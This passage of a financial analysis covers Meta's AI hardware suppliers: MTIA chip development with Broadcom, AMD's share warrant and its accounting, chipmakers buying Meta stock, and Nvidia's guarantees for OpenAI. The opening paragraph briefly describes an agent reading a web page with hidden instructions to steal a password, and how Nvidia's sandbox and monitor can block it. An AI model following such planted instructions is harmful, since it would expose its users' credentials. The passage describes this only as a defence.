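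The companies promised only to "consider" OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell runs an agent inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and websites the agent can reach. If an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to steal a password, the sandbox can stop it from following them. In Nvidia's reference design, the monitoring tool Sentry runs on BlueField-4, outside the agent's environment.

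If Meta installs BlueField-4, it will already have some of the hardware for Sentry. But Muse has its own sandboxes for running code, so Meta would have to decide whether Nvidia's software protects users better than its own.

### How Meta and Broadcom make a chip

Meta cannot manufacture MTIA chips. It needs other companies to help it turn a design into silicon, and the process usually goes like this:

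1. Meta studies its AI models and decides what the chip needs, such as the number of processing units, the amount of memory and the number formats.
2. Broadcom's engineers help turn this into a detailed design. They can add parts that Broadcom has already developed and tested, including the interfaces that move data between the chip, its memory and the network.
3. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, produces the silicon. Taiwan's TSMC has made earlier MTIA generations.
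4. A packaging plant joins several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory into one component.
5. Meta tests the finished chips, installs them in racks and writes the software they need.

Meta lists chip design, advanced packaging and networking as Broadcom's areas. Neither company has published exactly where Meta's design work ends and Broadcom's begins.

Most of the cost of designing a custom chip comes before the first one works, so the chip makes financial sense only if it is made in large numbers. If a design cost $500 million, for example, it would add $10,000 to the price of each chip in a run of 50,000, but only $1,000 in a run of 500,000. Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips by March 2026.

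Another risk is that a chip takes about two years to develop, and by then AI models may differ from those its engineers expected. Meta tries to reduce this risk by building MTIA from chiplets, separate pieces of silicon that it can upgrade one at a time. It says it can now produce a new chip roughly every six months. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also fit the same racks, so Meta doesn't need to redesign the data centre for each one.

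### What each MTIA generation does

The table follows Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), which describes the plans as of March.

| Chip | Main use | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 and 200 | Choosing posts and advertisements | Deployed |
| MTIA 300 | Training the models that choose them | In production |
| MTIA 400 | Generative AI, as well as recommendations | Lab tests finished |
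| MTIA 450 | Running generative AI models | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Running generative AI models | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

Recommendation models are one reason a company might want its own chip. More than 99% of such a model can be embedding tables, which are long lists of numbers that represent things like users, posts and advertisements. The tables are too big for one chip, so Meta spreads them over hundreds. During training, each chip constantly needs numbers stored on others, so communication between chips limits speed more than calculation does.

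A GPU uses the same circuits to calculate and to exchange data, so exchanging data slows its calculations. Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026) explain in *MTIA 300* how Meta avoided this. The MTIA 300 chip has 12 network connections inside its package and 16 separate engines that manage the traffic. Its calculations slow by less than 0.5% when it communicates at the same time.

Krishnamurthy and Bland, who work at Meta, say the chip outperforms general-purpose GPUs at this job. Outsiders can't easily check this because Meta keeps MTIA for its own use. But their explanation is convincing, and Meta has less reason to exaggerate than a chip seller does, since it relies on the chips it builds.

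Later MTIA generations are designed more for the work that Muse creates. The MTIA 400 comes in racks of 72, like Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and Meta can cool those racks in older data centres that lack pipes for liquid. Meta doubled the memory bandwidth for the MTIA 450, because bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text. The MTIA 500 adds another 50%. Meta said the 450 would have much more bandwidth than leading commercial chips, but it was comparing the 450 with products available in March, before Vera Rubin and Helios shipped in volume.

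Progress since March is less clear. In July, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Reuters report of Meta's plan to start production in September, but gave no evidence of how many chips would follow. Meta was still testing the MTIA 450, also called Arke, in mid-September, according to *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (The News International, 2026). If Meta keeps to its schedule, its own chips will compete with Nvidia's and AMD's for Muse workloads during 2027.

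### Broadcom's agreement and Hock Tan

In April 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would develop several more generations of its MTIA chips with Broadcom. The agreement includes a commitment of more than 1 gigawatt, the first phase of a multi-gigawatt rollout. It runs through 2029 and covers hundreds of thousands of processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029*.

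Broadcom's 1 gigawatt is a minimum, whereas AMD's 6 gigawatts is a maximum, so headlines that rank the deals by gigawatts can mislead.

Broadcom will also supply Ethernet technology for Meta's growing clusters. It has long made switch chips, and Meta has for years built some of its own switches around them. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 handles 102.4 terabits a second, the same as Nvidia's Spectrum-6, so the two companies compete directly for this part of Meta's spending.

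Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, sat on Meta's board for about two years, from early 2024. Alongside the April agreement, Meta announced that he would leave the board and become an adviser on its custom chips. Tom's Hardware attributed his departure to a conflict of interest, while Meta mentioned only the scale of the partnership.

Tan became an adviser six months before the share sale, so he would have had no vote when Meta's directors approved it. But he still guides Meta's plans for chips that his own company helps to make, so his conflict of interest is smaller but remains. There is no public evidence that this conflict affected Broadcom's interest in Meta's shares.

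Broadcom may not keep all of this work. *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) reports, citing industry sources, that Qualcomm and Broadcom would remain key partners for Meta's data centre chips, and that Arm and MediaTek were also involved.

### Google's chips

Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and rents them to Meta, although the two companies compete in advertising and AI. *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (财联社, 2026) cites reports in April that Meta had signed a multi-year agreement worth billions of dollars to use TPUs through Google's cloud service.

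Meta was using Google's TPUs to run AI models for real users by 22 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. The share sale began four days later, so the three chipmakers offered to invest in a customer that already had another supplier.

Meta may soon rent many more TPUs. Bloomberg reported on 2 December that it was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of them for five years from Crux AI, a venture of the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent company, Alphabet (summarised in Faisal (2026), *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*). The lease would take up three-quarters of the capacity that Crux plans to rent out in 2027. Meta was also near a separate agreement with Google Cloud. Each deal could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but neither had been signed and the terms could still change.

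### Why Meta buys from rivals

Meta (2026) wrote that it uses several suppliers because "there is no single chip that can meet all the demands." A chip for recommendations needs fast communication, one for running Muse needs fast memory, and one for training a large model needs high computing speed. Meta can save money by not paying for abilities a job doesn't use.

Meta probably also needs more chips than it could get from one company. It reportedly aims to have 14 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2027. The first gigawatt from each of AMD and Broadcom would provide about 7% of that, and the Crux lease less than 3%. The total includes machines Meta already has, but the remainder is so large that Nvidia will probably stay its most important supplier of AI hardware for some time.

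Meta says MTIA is central to its strategy. That is hard to reconcile with its plan to deploy millions of Nvidia chips, when it has deployed only hundreds of thousands of its own. SiliconANGLE thought the February deal raised doubts about Meta's in-house hardware. Those doubts look weaker after the agreement with Broadcom, but MTIA has proved itself mainly in recommendations, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining MTIA*, also describes as its main purpose. Meta has yet to show that its MTIA chips for generative AI can replace GPUs on a large scale.

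Having several suppliers also gives Meta more bargaining power. If Nvidia raises its prices, Meta can move some work to AMD, Google or its own chips.

Having several suppliers offers Meta less protection against shortages. TSMC makes the most advanced parts for Nvidia, AMD and Google as well as for Meta's own MTIA chips, and only three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. An earthquake in Taiwan or a memory shortage could delay all of Meta's suppliers at once.

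### The cost in software

To run ordinary AI programs on its MTIA chips, Meta had to build compilers, which translate a model into instructions for the chip, and a runtime, which manages memory and schedules the work. It also built a communication library, the chip's internal control software, and tools for finding faults. Nvidia and AMD provide much of this software with their GPUs, although Meta still has to test and tune it.

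PyTorch lets Meta's developers write a model once and run it on both GPUs and MTIA. Google's TPUs were harder to use because SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, needed Google's own framework, JAX, to run on them. In October, Google announced versions of both programs that work directly with PyTorch, and Tom's Hardware reported that most models would need little or no rewriting.

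Making a model run fast on a chip is harder than just making it run, because the most demanding operations need kernels, small programs written for that particular chip. For MTIA, Meta replaced the standard kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. If a model had 50 operations that needed their own kernels, supporting Nvidia, AMD, Google and MTIA would mean writing and maintaining up to 200 kernels. Meta has built AI agents to write some of them, which should reduce the work, but engineers still have to make sure a model gives equally good answers on every chip.

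Meta doesn't publish what using several kinds of chips costs, but it can spread the expense over a huge number of machines. It expects capital expenditure of at least $135 billion in 2026, and saving 1% of that would pay for 1,350 engineers at $1 million each. A smaller company would probably do better to choose one kind of chip and learn to use it well.

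## How does AMD's $1 billion compare with the AMD shares promised to Meta?

In October 2026, AMD promised to buy $1 billion of Meta stock. Eight months earlier, it had given Meta a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. Meta can get all of them only if it buys 6 gigawatts of GPUs, AMD's share price reaches $600 and several other conditions are met. At that price, the shares would be worth $96 billion. By 27 June, the date of AMD's last detailed report on the warrant, Meta had earned none of them.

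The ratio of 96 to 1 understates the difference. AMD pays the public offering price of $625 for each Meta share and gets stock worth about that much, so the purchase is an even exchange. When Meta uses the warrant, it pays a cent for an AMD share worth hundreds of dollars. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost because they then own a smaller part of the company.

### The terms of the warrant

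AMD issued the warrant on 23 February 2026, the day before it announced the agreement for up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), Meta made a binding commitment at the same time to buy the first gigawatt, either itself or through authorised buyers. AMD disclosed no such commitment for the other five gigawatts.

Meta has to meet four kinds of condition:

1. **Purchases.** AMD divided the 160 million shares into portions called tranches. The first tranche vests, meaning that Meta has earned it, once AMD has shipped 1 gigawatt of GPUs. All 160 million shares can vest only if purchases for Meta reach 6 gigawatts.
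2. **AMD's share price.** Vesting also requires AMD's shares to reach set prices, which rise to $600 for the final tranche.
3. **Technical and commercial conditions.** Even after a tranche has vested, Meta must meet further conditions before it can exercise the warrant and take the shares. AMD has not published them.
4. **Time.** The warrant expires at 5 p.m. New York time on 23 February 2031. Meta then loses any shares that have not vested or that it can't yet exercise. It would lose them sooner if AMD ended the purchase agreement for cause.

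If Meta has met every condition by the expiry date but is waiting for a regulator's approval, it gets up to 180 more days. It can't use that time to earn another tranche by buying more GPUs.

Meta would pay $1.6 million for all 160 million shares. It could also pay by giving up some of the shares, about 2,700 at a price of $600 each.

The warrant gives Meta no votes or dividends until it takes the shares. AMD had 1.632 billion shares outstanding at the end of July, so Meta would own 8.9% of the company if it took all 160 million and AMD issued no others. Many reports gave a figure of 10%, which is roughly the new shares as a percentage of the existing shares alone.

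Meta needs AMD's consent to transfer the warrant outside its own group of companies, but it can sell the shares once it has them. The main restriction is that it can't knowingly sell them to anyone on a list of restricted buyers, which AMD has kept confidential.

### Why $600 was not enough

Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reported that AMD's share price had risen above $600 by 7 October. That did not give Meta the 160 million shares, because the share price is only one of the conditions. Meta was still testing its first Helios racks that month and was far short of 1 gigawatt.

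AMD redacted the vesting schedule from its filing, so the example below uses invented tranches to show how the conditions work together. It assumes six equal tranches of 26.7 million shares, one for each gigawatt, with required share prices of $350, $400, $450, $500, $550 and $600. It also assumes that a price condition is met once AMD's shares have reached that price.

| GPUs bought for Meta | Highest AMD share price | Shares vested | Value at that price |
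|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 gigawatt | $610 | None | $0 |
| 1 gigawatt | $600 | 26.7 million | $16 billion |
| 6 gigawatts | $460 | 80 million | $37 billion |
| 6 gigawatts | $600 | 160 million | $96 billion |

The first row resembles Meta's position in October 2026. In the third row, Meta has bought everything it could under the agreement but gets only half the shares, because AMD's share price never reached the three highest levels. The real tranches may be unequal, and AMD could have made the first one small to encourage Meta to keep buying.

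AMD's shares soon fell again, closing at $504.80 on 30 October and $466.84 on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). At the lower price, the full 160 million shares would be worth about $75 billion.

AMD has not published how the agreement measures its share price, so it isn't clear whether the October peak will help Meta later. A contract can require the price to reach a set level on a single day, as an average over several weeks, or when the customer reaches a purchase target. If one day is enough, AMD's shares may already have met the price condition for every tranche, and Meta only has to buy the GPUs and meet the remaining conditions. If the price must be at the required level when Meta reaches each purchase target, AMD's shares will have to climb back to $600 before Meta can earn the last tranche.

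AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 27 June states that no warrant shares had vested or become exercisable. That was almost certainly still true in early November, because AMD will probably deliver most of the first gigawatt in 2027 or later.

Meta could also miss out on some of the shares because of the 2031 deadline. If AMD finished shipping the first gigawatt in the middle of 2027, Meta would have about three years and eight months to buy the other five, or nearly 1.4 gigawatts a year. That is almost half of the roughly 3 gigawatts AMD plans to deploy for all its customers in 2027, though the proportion would fall if AMD's output grows as the company intends.

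### How the warrant affects AMD's accounts

Under US accounting rules, a supplier treats most payments to a customer, whether in cash or shares, as a price cut and subtracts their value from its revenue. If the customer provides something distinct in return, such as advertising that the supplier could have bought from another company, the supplier records the payment as an ordinary cost, up to the value of what it received, and subtracts any excess from revenue.

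Suppose a chipmaker sells GPUs for $100 that cost it $50 to make, and gives the customer shares worth $10.

| | No shares | Shares for buying GPUs | Shares for a service worth $10 | Shares for a service worth $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $90 | $100 | $96 |
| Cost of the GPUs | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Cost of the service | – | – | $10 | $6 |
| Profit | $50 | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Profit falls by $10 whenever the chipmaker gives away the shares. The rule determines whether the accounts show a lower selling price or a higher cost, which matters because investors closely watch a chipmaker's revenue growth.

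Meta earns its AMD shares by buying GPUs, so the warrant belongs in the second column. In the warrant, the two companies agreed to treat it for income tax as a "sales discount, allowance, or rebate", not as payment for services. AMD might still argue that Meta also provides something distinct in return, such as help with the design of Helios. Tax rules and accounting rules are separate, but it would be awkward for AMD to describe the shares differently to the tax authorities and to investors.

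AMD would normally spread the reduction over the GPU sales that earn Meta the shares. It would also normally base the reduction on the warrant's value on the day it was granted, even if the shares were worth far more by the time Meta received them. On AMD's 24 February conference call (AMD, 2026), Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya valued the stock at roughly $30 billion, which implies a share price of about $190. The accounting value should be lower, because it must allow for the chance that AMD's shares never reach the required prices.

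The effect on revenue could still be large. *Story Stocks*, a market commentary from Briefing.com, estimated Meta's purchases at $60 billion to $100 billion over five years. If the warrant had a grant-date value of $20 billion (an invented figure) and Meta bought $80 billion of GPUs, AMD would report $60 billion of revenue, a quarter less. If AMD's shares were then at $600, Meta's stock would be worth $96 billion, but only $20 billion of that would have been deducted from revenue.

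Some of it could appear elsewhere in the accounts. AMD expects to classify the warrant as a liability, something it owes, until the warrant meets certain conditions for treatment as equity. Companies normally revalue such a liability every quarter and include the change in their profit, so a rise in AMD's share price would reduce its profit. If AMD had recorded a liability for 10 million shares and its share price rose by $50, it would report a loss of about $500 million.

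None of this had happened by 27 June. AMD reported that the warrant had not affected its accounts, and its note on the warrant gives no estimate of future reductions in revenue. AMD's second-quarter earnings of $1.38 a share allow for stock promised to employees but not for the warrant. Adding all 160 million of Meta's potential shares would have reduced that figure to about $1.26.

### How the Meta shares affect the chipmakers' accounts

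AMD's purchase of Meta stock is much simpler. Meta is AMD's customer, so the same revenue rule could in principle apply, but AMD gets shares worth what it pays. Its cash falls by $1 billion, its investments rise by $1 billion, and its revenue from Meta stays the same.

The result would be different if AMD had overpaid. If it had bought $1 billion of Meta shares at $700 each while other investors were paying $625, it would have overpaid by about $107 million. That would look like a payment to a customer, and AMD would probably have to subtract it from revenue. Buying in a public offering at the same price as everyone else avoids this problem.

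After the purchase, changes in Meta's share price affect AMD's profit every quarter. A US company normally values listed shares at market price and includes the gain or loss in net income, even if it hasn't sold any. AMD already does this with shares in other companies. On 27 June it had about $1.2 billion of long-term investments valued at quoted market prices, so adding $1 billion of Meta stock would nearly double that amount.

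Such investments can noticeably affect AMD's results. In the first half of 2026, AMD made a net gain of $549 million on its long-term investments, equal to 13% of its pre-tax income. If Meta's shares fell by 10% in a quarter, AMD would lose about $100 million on its new stake, or 4% of its second-quarter pre-tax income. AMD reports these gains and losses outside operating income, so investors can separate them from the profit on chips.

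Nvidia follows the same US rules, so a 10% fall in Meta's shares would cost it $300 million on a $3 billion stake. The effect would be harder to notice than at AMD because Nvidia's profits are much larger.

The Meta shares should first appear in AMD's accounts for the year ending 26 December 2026 and in Nvidia's for the quarter ending in January 2027, because both companies' third quarters ended before the offering was due to close.

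### The case that the warrant aligns the two companies

AMD presents the warrant as a way for both companies to gain from the same success. Meta gets nothing unless it buys GPUs on a very large scale, and it gets the full amount only if AMD's shareholders also do very well. AMD had 1.63 billion shares outstanding at the end of January (AMD, 2026), which would be worth about $310 billion at $190 each and about $980 billion at $600. Meta's $96 billion would equal about a seventh of the other shareholders' gain.

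Lisa Su also told analysts on the February call that AMD would benefit beyond the profit on Meta's orders. A customer running AMD's GPUs at this scale finds faults and improves the software, which makes the GPUs easier to sell to other customers. This is plausible because many potential customers have years of experience with Nvidia's software and much less with AMD's.

The custom GPU adds little to AMD's development costs, according to chief financial officer Jean Hu. AMD is adapting the MI450 and doesn't need to prepare a completely new chip design for manufacturing. Hu expected revenue of "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", and low development costs would let AMD keep more of that revenue as profit.

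Investors at first seemed to agree that the deal was good for AMD. Its shares rose by more than 9% before the market opened on 24 February, according to Fortune's *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to 100 billion* (2026). At $190 a share, a 9% rise would add about $28 billion to AMD's value. The warrant was public by then, so traders had presumably allowed for its cost. But premarket trading on the day of an announcement is only a rough guide to the value of a five-year agreement.

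### The case that it is a discount

Arya made the opposing argument on the same call. He estimated that AMD would earn $30 billion to $35 billion of net income from the agreement in return for about $30 billion of stock, which "seems like an even swap". He asked why AMD needed to give up 10% of its equity to sell the product if it was so good.

Su replied that the deal would increase AMD's earnings per share, and she is probably right. AMD earned $2.3 billion in the second quarter, about $9.2 billion a year at that rate. If Meta's orders added $6.5 billion a year, the middle of Arya's range spread over five years, AMD's profit would rise by about 70% and its share count by only 10%. Earnings per share would go from about $5.60 to $8.75. But this doesn't answer Arya's objection, because any deal that raised profit by more than 10% would increase earnings per share, however much AMD had given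 away to get it.

A better test compares the agreement with what Meta would have bought without the warrant. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, asked Su about this, noting that the terms looked the same as those AMD had given OpenAI. Su answered that AMD's new GPUs would have done well anyway, but that 6 gigawatts over five years was "transformational". Nobody outside the two companies can know how much Meta would have bought anyway, but if it was 3 gigawatts at the normal price, the warrant secured only three more, and each of those cost AMD's shareholders twice as much as it would have if the warrant had secured all six.

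The share price conditions also tie Meta's reward to its own behaviour less closely than they appear to. AMD's share price roughly tripled between February and early October, before Meta had received its first gigawatt. Investors' expectations of Meta's orders probably contributed to the rise, but AMD attributed its second-quarter growth in data centre sales to EPYC processors and the older MI350 GPUs, which it sells to many customers. Demand from those customers also increased Meta's potential reward.

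A discount paid in shares therefore costs AMD's shareholders most when AMD is doing well and could probably have sold its GPUs with a smaller discount. A fixed rebate of $30 billion would cost the same at any share price, but at $600 a share the full warrant would cost $96 billion, about three times as much. That is close to the top of the $60 billion to $100 billion range estimated for Meta's purchases, so even at the top of that range, Meta would in effect get almost all of its GPUs free. In return, AMD's shareholders had some protection, because shares that Meta never earned, or that had lost most of their value, would have cost them little.

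The shared interest may not last long either. Once Meta has received the shares, it can sell them. After that, it would have no more reason than any other customer to want AMD's stock to rise.

The warrant is best described as a discount that Meta earns by buying more. AMD and Meta themselves call it a discount for tax purposes, and a volume discount can give a customer a reason to stay with a supplier. The warrant was a defensible trade for AMD at February's share price, especially if Meta's orders help AMD win other customers, but it has since become much more expensive.

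It is harder to argue that AMD hid the discount, because it disclosed the number of shares, the one-cent price and the $600 level the day after it issued the warrant. But shareholders can't calculate how much of AMD they give up for each gigawatt, because AMD redacted the tranche sizes, the lower price levels and the final conditions. AMD classed these terms as confidential and "not material", although they determine how Meta could come to own almost 9% of the company.

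## Are the chipmakers financing their own sales?

In a literal sense, Nvidia and AMD are financing their own sales, because they promised $4 billion to a customer that will spend far more on their chips. But Meta could have bought the chips without their money. The criticism applies much more to some of the chipmakers' other customers, especially OpenAI.

### How the money could return

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier puts money into a customer that spends money on the supplier's products. The supplier may buy the customer's shares, lend to it or guarantee its debts. In the case of Nvidia's $3 billion, the circle would look like this:

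1. Nvidia pays $3 billion for Meta shares in the October offering.
2. The banks on the other side of the forward contract keep the money until Meta delivers new shares, which may not be until November 2027.
3. Meta receives the cash and adds it to the money from advertising and borrowing that pays for its data centres.
4. Meta buys Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia records the payment as revenue.

Nobody can trace the dollars past the third step, since Meta also spends on land, power equipment and other companies' chips. In the extreme case, Meta would spend all $3 billion on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia would then have its $3 billion back and still own $3 billion of Meta stock. The hardware would cost Nvidia about $750 million to make, based on its gross margin of about 75% in the quarter that ended in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

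That would be a bargain only if the share purchase caused the order. If Meta would have bought the same hardware anyway, Nvidia would have made the same profit on it without buying any shares. The share purchase would be an ordinary investment, which could gain or lose money. So the main question is whether the chipmakers' money led to orders that Meta would not otherwise have placed.

### The case against the chipmakers

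Nvidia depends on a small number of very large customers. Hyperscale companies, the biggest cloud and internet firms, accounted for $60.1 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the October quarter, so Nvidia has a reason to help if one of them runs short of cash. In the third quarter, Meta's capital expenditure exceeded its cash from operations by $2.1 billion, and $4 billion would cover almost two such gaps. A critic could argue that the suppliers' money, though small compared with Meta's budget, pays for the part that Meta can't fund from its own business.

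Outsiders also have trouble telling which sales depend on such help. Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, told MarketWatch that investors need to know how much revenue represents "independent customer demand" and how much comes from spending that companies in the same ecosystem support with investments. Supported spending may not continue if the chipmaker stops investing, so a dollar of revenue from it should be worth less to a shareholder than a dollar from independent demand, which is likely to continue.

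Nvidia's published results don't show how much of its revenue comes from customers it has invested in. The company divides data centre revenue by type of customer, and the category for AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew by 195% in a year to $47.5 billion. Hyperscale revenue grew by about 70%, judging by the $51.2 billion total that Nvidia reported for data centres a year earlier. The faster-growing category includes young cloud companies in which Nvidia owns shares, but it also includes many customers that have never received money from Nvidia.

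Nvidia has also bought shares in many companies besides Meta. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to 26 July, compared with $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025 (Nvidia, 2026). That was 24% of its revenue and 57% of its cash from operations for the period. Its investments in listed shares and in securities with no public market rose from $35 billion to $94 billion, partly because they gained value.

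Some of that money went to companies that are not major customers, and Nvidia also invests in its own suppliers. Even so, Nvidia was using more than half of its operating cash to buy stakes in other businesses while its sales were doubling. Investors have good reason to ask how the investments and the sales are related.

### Why the chipmakers wanted to invest

Ryan Lee, a senior vice president at the fund provider Direxion, was not surprised by the three suppliers' interest. He told MarketWatch that chipmakers need companies like Meta to keep spending. In his view, the AI build-out now needs more capital than is widely available, and "there's only so many people and companies and entities" able to provide it. Meta therefore has to compete with other AI developers for money as well as chips.

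Bob Lang, founder of the options-trading service Explosive Options, thought the chipmakers had a "vested interest" in their biggest customers' ability to raise funds. He also questioned how much longer lenders would be willing to finance borrowing on this scale. If he is right, chipmakers have more reason to help customers sell shares, because a customer that can no longer borrow cheaply may buy fewer chips.

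Neither Nvidia nor AMD said it bought Meta shares to finance its own sales. In Nvidia's October announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang spoke of optimising Meta's infrastructure "end to end" so that Muse could reach billions of people, but did not explain why this required $3 billion of Meta stock. AMD presented its investment as part of a strategic partnership.

Huang had given a fuller answer a year earlier, when he was asked about Nvidia's investments in AI companies. He stressed the importance of having Nvidia's chips run all the leading AI models, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," he said. The motive is to strengthen Nvidia's market position. Developers write software for the chips that the leading models use, and that software makes the chips more attractive to other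 customers.

Rivalry may have mattered too. Meta had been using Google's processors and developing its own with Broadcom, so Nvidia and AMD were competing for the rest of its budget. Once Meta invited its suppliers to invest, none of them would have wanted to be the only one to refuse. There is no evidence that Meta pressured them, but even without a threat, they may have worried about how a refusal would look.

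Nvidia had plenty of money to invest. It returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the October quarter alone, more than nine times what it promised Meta. *NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom May Invest in Meta, Their Own Biggest Customer* (Jadeja, 2026) described the suppliers as putting their own capital behind Meta's demand for computing power and predicted that Meta's shares would reach $804 within a year. An investor who believed that forecast would have bought the shares at $625 whether or not it sold chips.

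### How much could $5 billion pay for?

The table compares the possible $5 billion and the promised $4 billion with Meta's finances. The 2026 forecast is the midpoint of Meta's range.

| | Total | $5 billion as a share | $4 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold in October | $37.5 billion | 13% | 11% |
| Cash from operations, January to September 2026 | $96.9 billion | 5.2% | 4.1% |
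| Capital expenditure forecast for 2026 | $140 billion | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Non-cancelable commitments | $454.5 billion | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Even the full $5 billion would pay for only 13 days of Meta's capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. Using 2026 spending also favors the critics' argument, because Meta may not receive the money from its common stock until late 2027.

The investments are also small relative to the suppliers' revenue. Nvidia's revenue for the first three quarters and its forecast for the fourth total about $424 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2027. If Meta spent all of Nvidia's $3 billion that year on Nvidia orders it would not otherwise have placed, those orders would make up 0.7% of Nvidia's sales. AMD expects revenue of about $30 billion in the second half of 2026, and its $1 billion investment would be 3% of that.

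These are averages, so they don't answer the critics' argument about the last few billion dollars. But Meta had other ways to find that money and wouldn't have cancelled a chip order because it was $4 billion short. According to *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter based on company filings, Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending $26.2 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Stopping buybacks saved it more than five times as much as the chipmakers might invest. Meta also took on $24.9 billion of new debt in those nine months and still had about $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

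Cape Fear Advisors also object to treating "circular" as an accusation. "Circular financing is ordinary", they write, and the simplest example is an unpaid invoice. A chipmaker that delivers a processor and waits 60 days for payment has lent its customer the price for that time. Nvidia's customers owed it $63 billion in July, 21 times its planned stake in Meta. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds all circular financing suspicious. But invoices are due within weeks, so a supplier soon finds out if a customer can't pay, while a shareholder may wait years to discover that the customer's business was weak.

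### Would the sale have succeeded anyway?

Other buyers would almost certainly have supplied the chipmakers' $4 billion, because the common stock was about five times oversubscribed. If so, the chipmakers' purchase did not increase what Meta could spend on chips.

Critics could reply that the chipmakers' participation may have attracted some of those other buyers. In that case, the chipmakers brought Meta more money than they invested themselves.

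Share prices on the day of the launch offer little support for this. Meta's shares rose 1.6% before the market opened, according to TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending*, but ended the day 1.9% lower. News of the sale and of the chipmakers' interest came out together, so the prices don't show how the shares would have moved if Meta had not named the chipmakers. The early rise could have been a response to the chipmakers' interest, the size of the sale or the general market.

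The possible benefit to Meta is easier to bound. If the suppliers' involvement raised the offering price by 1%, Meta gained about $250 million on $25 billion of stock. If it raised the price by 5%, a large effect for a company that thousands of analysts follow, Meta gained about $1.2 billion, which is still less than 1% of its capital expenditure for a year.

Professional investors also had a reason to discount the signal, because they knew that the three companies sell to Meta and profit when it spends, even if Meta's shareholders don't. A pension fund that buys Meta stock has to expect a good return on it, but Nvidia could accept a poor return on $3 billion of stock if the purchase protected a much larger amount of sales.

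### Did Meta have to order chips in return?

Nobody has published evidence that the share purchase financed the chipmakers' own sales. Cape Fear Advisors found that the chipmakers had indicated interest at the same price and on the same terms as other buyers.

The timing is also evidence against a simple exchange. Meta had made its main agreements with all three suppliers by April, six months before the share sale. Even the plan for more Vera processors was not entirely new in October. The companies had already mentioned a possible large-scale deployment in 2027, according to Newsquawk's *Nvidia Corp NVDA announces multiyear strategic partnership with Meta*.

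This rules out the October share purchases as payment for the February and April agreements, but they could still be connected with later orders. The public terms let Meta choose how many more chips to buy, and from whom, after the first deliveries. Meta and Nvidia were clearly discussing hardware and shares at the same time, since they announced both in one release. They may have informally understood that supporting the offering would help the relationship, and that would not appear in a filing.

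A secret written condition seems unlikely because it would expose both companies to lawsuits from other investors in the offering, and Nvidia's possible gain would be tiny compared with its sales. A general expectation of goodwill is much more plausible, and companies that depend on each other often have one.

### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, depends much more on its suppliers' money than Meta does. It has no advertising business like Meta's to pay for years of construction, so it may be unable to build a data centre without a supplier's help.

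In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed the systems, and OpenAI would buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, as GamesBeat reported. Nvidia and OpenAI openly linked the investment to the hardware, whereas Meta and the chipmakers did not. The plan, a letter of intent, did not go ahead in that form. In February 2026, OpenAI instead announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round.

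Nvidia's support for OpenAI's Ohio data centres has also changed. In July 2026, Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee and $350 billion of chip financing, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). In August it signed a much narrower agreement. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains the new terms.

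SB Energy will build and own the site, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. Nvidia guarantees the value of the finished data centres, up to $105 billion. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. Even then, SB Energy must first try to rent the site to someone else at the same price, and then try to sell it. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed a building at $10 billion and SB Energy could sell it for only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

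OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays out, but that promise is worth least when Nvidia would need it, because an insolvent company can't repay its debts in full. The sale value of the buildings protects Nvidia better, but it would probably fall too if OpenAI failed, since other AI companies might be in trouble at the same time.

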